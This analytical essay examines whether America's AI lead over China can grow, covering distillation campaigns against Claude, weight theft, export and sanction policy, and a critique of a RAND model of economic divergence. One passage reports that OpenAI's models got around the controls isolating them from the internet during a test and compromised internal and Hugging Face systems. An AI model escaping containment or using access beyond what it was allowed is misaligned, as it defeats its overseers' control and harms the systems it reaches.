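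Evidence about the cause would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare the improvements the two groups found. If a model one point higher on the index consistently raised research output by more than 15%, the loop would be strong enough by their central calculation.

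Such a trial at an American company would still cover only one side. A Chinese laboratory might get the same gain from its own models a few months later. Both would then speed up, and the capability gap would grow but the lag in time would not. The loop would be widening the lead in time only if AI assistants cut the time American laboratories take to triple their software efficiency from roughly a year to six months, while Chinese laboratories that reached the same level of AI took noticeably longer to triple theirs.

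## How can a follower catch up, and can the leader stop it?

If AI systems build their own successors, a follower might not have to repeat the leader's work. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks discussed earlier, illustrated this objection with an imagined series of OpenAI models in which GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower that gets access to GPT-8 can have it train GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The feedback loop would work for anyone who had the latest model, not only for the company that built it.

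The follower would save less than this suggests. Suppose the cost of training triples with each generation, so that the four models cost 1, 3, 9 and 27 units. Skipping the first three saves 13 units out of 40, and the follower still needs 27 units for GPT-9. The follower also skips the research behind the earlier models, which may be the larger saving. But OpenAI has GPT-8 too, so with equal chips and skill the follower would finish GPT-9 no sooner than OpenAI, and with fewer chips it would finish later. The follower could take the lead, as Whitfill imagined, only if OpenAI slowed down or used its own model badly. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that a lead would grow than to expect the follower to overtake.

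OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself until it had finished GPT-9. If each generation takes four months, a follower that relies on buying access would start four months late and, at equal speed, stay four months behind. But OpenAI would lose four months of sales of its best product, and those sales pay for chips. It would also lose the help of customers, who find faults and uses that a company's own staff miss. An American competitor that did sell its best model could take those customers. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that no leading laboratory will soon risk withdrawing the API that other companies use to build on its models.

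A company could instead sell its best model but ration it. Automated research takes many queries, so capping each customer's queries would hinder it more than it would hinder ordinary office work. But the cap would turn away the customers who spend the most, and it works only if the company knows who its customers are. The company would help followers less if it sold only weaker general models, strong models for narrow tasks, or the products of AI work, such as a new drug. Allied governments and companies would then depend on second-best American tools, and some might prefer a Chinese open-weight model they could run themselves.

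Whitfill's problem already exists in a milder form. Anthropic's *2028* paper says that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research, as well as copying the models' answers. How much a follower gains depends on whether it obtains the leader's ideas, the model's answers or the model itself.

### Ideas, open models and people

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. Gaps this large exist. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argues that a shortcut makes up for missing compute only if it helps the laboratories with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because if both can use it equally well, the leaders still have ten times the compute.

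A follower can learn a method from published research and, sometimes more usefully, learn that it works. Papers usually leave out failed attempts and many practical details. Even so, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information about it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

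This kind of imitation still takes time. A follower that understood a new method the day it was released might need another three months for the training run. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they cannot simply look up what works. The leader can also copy the follower's published methods, such as GRPO, DeepSeek's efficient form of reinforcement learning.

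An open-weight release gives a follower a finished model to run, modify and query as much as it likes. The weights do not include the training data or the research that produced them, so the follower may still be unable to build the next model. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the many derivative models that followed.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so this channel helps American developers too. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Open releases also spread abilities among the followers. If one Chinese laboratory learns something from an American model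 and publishes the weights of its own model, the others can learn it without using the American model.

Researchers know much of what documents leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets, but Abiri argues that they don't stop this general skill from spreading when researchers change jobs. He cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, though this figure doesn't show where they went afterwards. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for price differences. Migration may therefore help the leader overall, but one well-informed person moving the other way could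 pass on an important method.

### The falling cost of a known result

A follower only has to match what the leader has already achieved, and the cost of doing so falls quickly. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. The cost fell by a little more than a factor of three each year, close to Amodei's guess of four. Abiri also cites a 280-fold fall in the price of using AI models between November 2022 and October 2024. That price depends on the chips, the model's size and the seller's profit margin, so it is weak evidence about training costs.

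Some followers have caught up much faster. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that went into OpenAI's o1, though it calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. R1 came out only months after o1, whereas a tenfold saving would take 20 months at Amodei's rate of software progress. DeepSeek already knew that reasoning models worked, which OpenAI had to discover, so the compute needed to repeat a result may fall much faster than it would from general software progress alone.

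By the formula from the discussion of chips, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by 20 months if the compute needed to reproduce a known result falls fourfold each year, by 12 months if it falls tenfold, and by eight months if it falls 30-fold. The measured lag is about four to eight months. If the compute gap is tenfold, then either the compute the follower needs must be falling at least 30-fold a year, or the follower must be adding chips, or something else must be making up for the missing compute.

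Not all of these savings reach a laboratory with few chips. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so they help the side with more chips most. A laboratory also needs compute to test which published methods still work at a larger scale. And training a model with less compute does not provide the chips to run it. A follower that matches last winter's frontier model with a tenth of the chips can still run only a tenth as many copies, unless its version also needs less compute to run.

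### How much distillation transfers

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many questions and trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The student learns what a good solution looks like much faster than it would by trial and error. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning. Lambert points out in the Interconnects piece that the student has to attempt the problems itself during this stage, and that generating these attempts takes most of the compute. Distillation therefore gives the student a good start, but the laboratory still needs its own chips for reinforcement learning.

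Distillation also lets a laboratory with money but few chips pay for answers computed on someone else's chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and he says American developers of open models use it for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours. If so, a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is released.

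In the same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, as Defense One (2026) reported. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. These are companies' accusations against their competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, although Anthropic said that it had high confidence in its attributions and that other companies had confirmed some of them.

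Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) between them if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thought that so much material could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

He dismissed DeepSeek's share as negligible, but that is less obvious. At the same length, 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. The content of DeepSeek's requests matters more than the token count. Anthropic says some requests had Claude grade answers or reword replies on politically sensitive subjects, which would teach a model little about solving problems. Others had Claude write out its reasoning step by step, which would teach it more.

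Anthropic concludes that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Lambert does not think distillation is a crucial factor, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure in months how it affects China's lag. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better.

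If Lambert is right, withholding only the newest model may leave much distillation intact. But he also expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field, citing as an example a difficult physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A leader that withholds a model with a new ability would therefore keep followers from using distillation where it would help them most.

Other sceptics provide less evidence. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that answers from frontier models are a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that losing access to those answers would greatly slow Chinese laboratories. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding lists China's dependence on distillation among seven unfounded assumptions in Anthropic's paper. He addresses it in a footnote that refers readers to Lambert and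 mentions that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. The settlement is not evidence about how much Chinese models have gained from Claude.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says that Moonshot independently developed its methods for making many agents work together.

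The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. On 22 July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand. If both accusations are true, K3's success does not show how well copying works without advanced chips.

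*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the following day, and that experts had doubts about the timing. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little more than a month to collect answers and train on them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Earlier versions of Claude could have had one, since Moonshot had allegedly been collecting their answers for months. Lambert attributes K3's tendency to call itself Claude to training on Claude's answers, because a model that learns to predict another's answers also picks up its recurring phrases.

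Epoch AI tries to estimate how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, the largest student scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, and the smallest scored 28.9%. On one mathematics benchmark, the students did as well as models trained with at least hundreds of times more compute. On a science benchmark, the saving was only several-fold. Savings across a broad range of abilities are harder to measure. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

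The formula converts such a saving into months. The table shows how much longer the lag would eventually become if distillation stopped completely, assuming software becomes four times as efficient each year.

| Compute the follower saves by distilling | Added lag with a fixed stock of chips | Added lag with a stock that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
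| 4 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 6 times | 15.5 months | 10.3 months |

If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs fourfold, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. That implies a lag of five to eight months, which is close to the measured lag. Without distillation, the lag would grow to 13 to 20 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. If distillation reduces the compute needed only 1.5-fold, as Lambert's account might suggest, ending it would add two to four months, and something else would have to explain why China is so close.

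The table uses a fixed multiple for each saving, but a follower might save a lot on coding and almost nothing on a subject where it has no training problems of its own. The table also leaves out the possibility that a distilled model could overtake the model it learned from. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. He thinks it is unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier this way.

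### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

Someone who steals a company's research records gets what publications leave out, including failed experiments and the results of runs that required a large stock of chips. Aschenbrenner worried about this kind of theft. The thief still has to train a model, though. According to a press report that Abiri cites, an intruder stole internal details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, but that incident does not show how much such information speeds up a competitor.

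Theft of the weights is the strongest form of Whitfill's objection. The follower gets GPT-8 itself, even if OpenAI has never sold it, and can have it work on GPT-9 without caps or monitoring. The follower can also distil the stolen model without limit.

A follower that copies the leader's weights does not get the leader's chips. The earlier calculation showed that, without those chips, it falls behind again unless it keeps copying. The weights also do not contain a readable account of how the leader made them. A follower that stole both the weights and the research records would be much better placed to build the next model than one that stole only one of the two.

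A model's size gives its owner some protection against theft. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, and copying it through a connection limited to ten million bits a second would take more than nine days. Strict limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights would therefore give a company time to notice a theft. But a model on sale to the public has to run in many data centres, and every copy is another target. A hostile state could also recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before the company installed it. Keeping the best model for internal use leaves fewer copies to guard and also keeps the model's answers private.

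An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt the companies' security. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) cites OpenAI's admission that its own models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a test. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They started inside OpenAI's network, which an outside attacker would first have to enter, and the incident does not show that anyone could have taken the weights. Still, a company that could not contain its own models during a test would probably struggle against a determined intelligence service.

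### What companies and Washington have tried

The most direct defence against distillation is to detect it and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic says it has built systems that recognise suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on the kinds of account copiers exploit most, and begun working to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about suspected copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but Fedasiuk considers an outright ban unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

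He therefore wants Washington to punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself, which every AI laboratory uses. On 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of deliberate campaigns to extract the abilities of American models in a White House memo. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that Kratsios promised to work with American companies to identify them. After the release of K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

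In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cyber defence agency jointly warned about distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

Congress moved more slowly. A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

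Two House members introduced a second bill in October that would have a federal standards agency define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance. One of them, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that China might be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, so it could spend the savings on overtaking America later. Harrigan gave no source for the percentages. His theory also does not account for chip restrictions, since China could not easily spend those savings on advanced American chips if Washington still restricts their sale.

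Sanctions could cut a laboratory off from American suppliers and customers, but they cannot remove what its models have already learned. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent laboratories. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products, though video clips and records of how people use their phones are poor substitutes for worked solutions to hard research problems.

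Companies can also withhold a model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because it could find and exploit flaws in software. One partner, the Firefox browser team, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. The restriction gave defenders a head start and kept the model's answers away from most potential copiers. It also prevented Anthropic from selling its most capable model to most of its customers.

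In June, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). The department cited national security concerns without defining them, so preventing distillation may not have been the reason.

Such an order would add little protection against Chinese copying, because Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China and people who open fraudulent accounts can lie about their nationality. The order would mostly affect honest customers elsewhere, such as a British hospital or a Japanese manufacturer. If it also covered employees, American laboratories would have to keep their best models from many of their own researchers. A month earlier, Anthropic had urged Washington to promote American AI abroad so that other countries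 would not come to depend on China's. Foreign customers who have lost access to a model once have a reason to keep a Chinese alternative ready.

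## What does a formal model of two competing blocs show?

A follower that copies the leader's models still lacks the leader's income. If the leader keeps spending that income on more chips, its economic lead could keep growing even if its models stay only slightly better. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND (Sytsma, 2026), models both this possibility and an intelligence explosion in one set of equations.

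Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a state of competition in which economic feedback makes an initial lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The term is adapted from Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but is weaker, because it refers only to a large difference in resources, whether or not the richer side could or would use them to dominate the other.

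### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each produces a single good using capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a person can. Three gaps separate the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI and production methods are. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more work the leader gets from AI across its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

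Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 means five times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that is twice as good becomes four times as good after one doubling and 16 times as good after two.

Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

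change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the head start. They give the leader extra growth for three to 24 months and then fade. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology becomes about 65% better than the follower's in a year, before any feedback. Δy is the income gap, and the table explains the other symbols. (λx, λz and λh are single symbols, and neither they nor β are the exponents in the earlier research equation.)

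| Coefficient | Meaning | Range simulated | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How quickly research loses its value; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
| β | How much technology improves through experience of running AI | 0 to 1 | No data |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | No data |
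| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| μ | How much extra income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |

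A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap every five years if nothing else affected it. The β term uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because a bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

Income depends on technology, deployment, and how quickly investment responds to them. If capital moves quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. When hardware is short, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in that sum. If capital moves slowly, the income gap starts at 70% of the sum and grows as the leader saves and invests. Sytsma runs half the simulations with fast capital and half with slow capital, and finds that slow capital delays divergence but cannot prevent it.

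### When a gap grows by itself

Once the head start has faded, only feedback can keep a gap growing. The simplest kind is an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's technology pulls away faster the further ahead it is. The model represents this as a λx above zero. With the other coefficients in their simulated ranges, any positive λx makes the gaps diverge.

A deployment flywheel can make the gap grow even when technology leaks to the follower and λx is negative. Better technology leads to more deployment, and experience from deployment improves the technology. The deployment gap settles where the push from better technology balances the follower's catching up, which happens at ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. Deployment on that scale then adds β × ρ/|λz| × Δx to the technology gap each year, while leaks remove |λx| × Δx. The gain exceeds the loss when

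βρ > λx × λz.

The flywheel needs enough hardware to run all the AI that the leader wants to deploy. When hardware is short, the feedback goes through the leader's income instead. Better technology raises income, the leader spends some of it on hardware, and the hardware lets it run more AI and learn more. Sytsma calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop. If capital moves quickly, the gap grows when

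βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the poorer follower cannot afford to build as much.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several scenarios, including a "stable gap" and a "development flywheel". The table puts those values into the two conditions.

| Scenario | λx, λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | Flywheel condition | Reinvestment condition |
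|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the gap grows | 0.010 < 0.015, so it shrinks |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 > 0.04, so the gap grows | 0.09 > 0.02, so it grows |

The "stable gap" is stable only because the leader is short of hardware. If hardware were plentiful, the leader's AI-assisted research would make the gap grow. Under the shortage, the gap shrinks but takes about 32 years to halve. Raising β and μ by a fifth each would make it grow instead, but so slowly that an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart after 20 years.

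In the development flywheel scenario, the gap would double about once a year if hardware were plentiful, and would still double every four and a half years if it were scarce.

Both conditions depend on β. If β is zero, the left side of each is zero and neither loop can make a gap grow, however much the leader earns or invests. Sytsma acknowledges having no data on β. AI companies learn from their customers, but that does not show that a whole economy's use of AI improves its technology fast enough to outpace imitation.

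The equations also leave out any direct effect of hardware on technology, which Sytsma sets to zero for simplicity. Chips therefore improve the leader's technology only by letting it deploy more AI. In Anthropic's version of the argument, chips improve technology by allowing more experiments. One could read β as covering both effects, but its value would then depend on how far AI researchers can substitute for experimental compute, which is unresolved.

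### Where the explosion's strength comes from

The upper limit for λx, 0.50, starts from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software efficiency, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automating research makes this four times as fast, so the extra growth is three times 1.4. Only half of software progress counts towards a bloc's general technology, and only a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap between the blocs after the follower has copied what it can. That gives

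λx = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

Estimates that better algorithms account for 40% to 60% of progress at the frontier give some support to the figure of one half. The quarter, which is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to absorb, is an assumption. If that share were a tenth, λx would be 0.21, and if it were zero, this source of divergence would disappear. Distillation and theft, on which the evidence is disputed, enter the model only through this share, which nobody has measured.

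The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. That might be true for some months, but the simulations cover 20 years. A follower that automated later would also get a speed-up.

The model also puts the result in the wrong term. The calculation finds that the leader's technology improves by 0.5 log units a year more than the follower's. That constant difference in growth rates should enter the equation as a fixed amount, as φ does. The model instead enters it as λ, which is multiplied by the size of the gap, x, so the difference in growth rates increases as the gap widens.

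Suppose the technology gap starts at 0.25, which means the leader is 28% ahead. With a fixed addition of 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be about 16 times as good as the follower's after five years and about 190 times as good after ten. With λx at 0.5 instead, it would be about 21 times as good after five years and about 13 quadrillion times as good after ten. The fixed addition would stop when the follower automated, but a positive λx would keep widening the gap for as long as the leader was ahead.

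### The 4,000 simulations

Because many of the model's coefficients are uncertain, Sytsma drew each of those at random from its range, with every value equally likely. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and capital speed, and counts an outcome as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio. With μ at the top of its range, the leader would then spend ten times the follower's annual output on hardware each year.

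| Head start | Runs that converge (fast / slow capital) | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

About a fifth of the runs converge, however long the head start. A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes whether the gap grows or shrinks. This result follows almost entirely from the form of the equations, in which the coefficients determine the direction and the head start determines only the size of the gap when the feedback takes over. The result is therefore not evidence that the size of America's present lead is unimportant.

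Not all the diverging runs produce a significant lead. More than a quarter of the 4,000 runs diverge without reaching the 100-fold threshold, and in those runs the leader is on average only 30% richer after 20 years. Few runs fall in between. Lowering the threshold to 50-fold would raise the share of runs that reach it by only about one percentage point.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx, reaching it in about ten years on average. Reinvestment in hardware accounts for another 80 runs and the deployment flywheel for the remaining two. According to a summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, some explosions reach that gap in three years, and the median for runs without an explosion is 14.5 years.

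The flywheel is rare because the leader runs short of hardware. The flywheel's own condition is easy to meet. With β and ρ both at 0.5, their product is 0.25, while λx × λz can be at most 0.108. But growing deployment soon uses up the leader's spare hardware, and after that only reinvestment can keep the gap growing.

The 96% also depends on how often the simulations assume an explosion. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. The following breakdown is calculated from Sytsma's tables but does not appear in them.

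| | Runs, approximately | Reach a 100-fold gap | Converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx above zero | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) | 0 |
| λx below zero | 1,500 | 82 (5%) | 844 (56%) |
| All runs | 4,000 | 2,024 (51%) | 844 (21%) |

Without an explosion, the blocs converge in more than half the runs, and the gap between them reaches 100-fold in only about one in 18. An extreme economic lead can therefore arise in the model without AI that speeds up its own improvement, but it rarely does.

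The summary reports that 40% to 60% of the simulations reached a 100-fold gap, and concludes that decisive dynamics need no exceptional assumptions. That share could be much lower with a different range for λx. If λx had a 25% chance of being positive, the same success rates would give an overall share of about 24%, and with a 10% chance, about 13%. Sytsma describes the runs as an exploration of deep uncertainty, and the percentages can't be read as probabilities. Nobody knows whether a technology gap that reinforces itself for 20 years is an exceptional assumption, and random sampling doesn't help answer that.

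### Can a follower act once it is far behind?

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then adopts one of two policies and keeps it for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and infrastructure and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader's AI can spread, for example through standards and purchasing rules in other countries. Each policy has a weak, medium and strong version.

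| Policy | 100-fold gaps averted, with an explosion | 100-fold gaps averted, without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial fails to prevent a 100-fold gap, it still delays the gap by 1.3 years in runs with an explosion and by 6.9 years in runs without one. The 6.9-year figure comes from only about 80 cases.

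The policy sizes Sytsma chose explain much of the contrast. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. That is a substantial change where λx is −0.2, but where λx is 0.3, the technology gap remains almost as self-reinforcing as before. The same policy also cuts β and μ by 30% each, which roughly halves their product and so the left side of the reinvestment condition. In the development flywheel scenario, the left side falls from 0.09 to 0.044, while the right side rises from 0.02 to 0.042. The gap then grows by less than 1% a year instead of 15%.

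Containment does little because it mainly affects the link between technology and deployment, which drops out of the reinvestment condition when hardware is short. Only containment's small effect on β then remains.

The results therefore suggest that denial works well against an economic lead but badly against an explosion, if the follower's policies can change the coefficients by about as much as Sytsma assumes. The results don't show how hard it would be to slow automated research.

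Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial averts about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it starts early enough, but that share falls quickly as the follower waits. The conclusion fits the runs without an explosion less well. In those, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and stronger denial raises the share of fivefold gaps averted from 30% to 93%.

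In the model, the follower tries to deny technology to the leader, which is the reverse of the real contest. The US and its allies control the supply of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so China could not simply adopt the policy that performs best in the table. The simulations also do not test whether a leader would turn a shrinking lead into a growing one by denying technology to the follower, which is what American export controls would have to do.

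### Coefficients that never change

Each run keeps the same coefficients for 20 years, apart from the policy changes. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is a doubtful assumption for an intelligence explosion, which would eventually use up the possible improvements. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model an explosion in which each doubling of software efficiency makes further research less productive, until no more progress is possible. They guess that AI able to automate its own research could still improve its efficiency by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

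The leader might reach those limits soon. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, or about four factors of ten a year. At that speed the leader would reach the ceiling in one and a half to four years, whereas a 100-fold income gap takes ten years on average to develop in Sytsma's explosions. The software gap would then start to close, and λx would turn negative. Whether the leader stayed ahead would depend on how much hardware it had built with its extra income, so in a realistic explosion reinvestment could matter more than the 96% implies.

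The follower could also find it easier to catch up as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma says in a footnote that stronger catching up at larger gaps would turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap. The size of that gap depends on how quickly the effect grows. For technology alone, if λx is 0.3 when the two sides are level and falls by 0.05 for each log unit of the gap, the leader's technology ends up about 400 times as good as the follower's. If λx falls by 0.1 instead, the ratio stops at about 20. Moderately stronger catching up could therefore keep many runs from reaching the 100-fold mark.

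In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter gives a reason to doubt that catch-up would speed up enough to keep pace with the leader. The commenter argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if China made progress at 100 times the normal rate, its ideas would not reach the US 100 times faster. That seems right for knowledge that spreads through people and papers. Distillation can be faster, but its speed is also limited.

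### Work that only people can do, and other countries

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. The model therefore describes a world after artificial general intelligence arrives, and its head start is a lead in using such AI, not America's lead in 2026. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption using the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between people and AI. Sytsma argues that people's remaining contribution dampens the feedback at first, but less so as AI does more of the work.

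That is true only if σ is above 1. If σ is 0.5, so that people and AI complement each other, and the two contribute equally at first, an unlimited supply of AI can at most double the effective amount of labour. A leader could then deploy far more AI than the follower and gain little income from it. It would gain much more by finding ways for AI to do the jobs that still needed people.

In the model, hardware is a single quantity that grows with income. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, separate it into chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, each of which takes a different time to expand. A shortage of electricity can stop a country's AI capacity from growing even if it has plenty of chips. They expect capacity to rise quickly and then level off, later if the country can draw on foreign suppliers and earlier if an adversary attacks its data centres or supply chains. Their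 model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it cannot show how soon these limits would stop reinvestment. Under such limits, however, μ would fall as the leader grew.

Sytsma's model leaves out foreign suppliers, allies and trade in goods. These omissions matter because even the US relies on other countries for its hardware, and a follower with a small income could still borrow from other countries or sell to them. The model's leader and follower also have no strategy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the US and China as players in a game and finds that each does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow fastest by cooperating.

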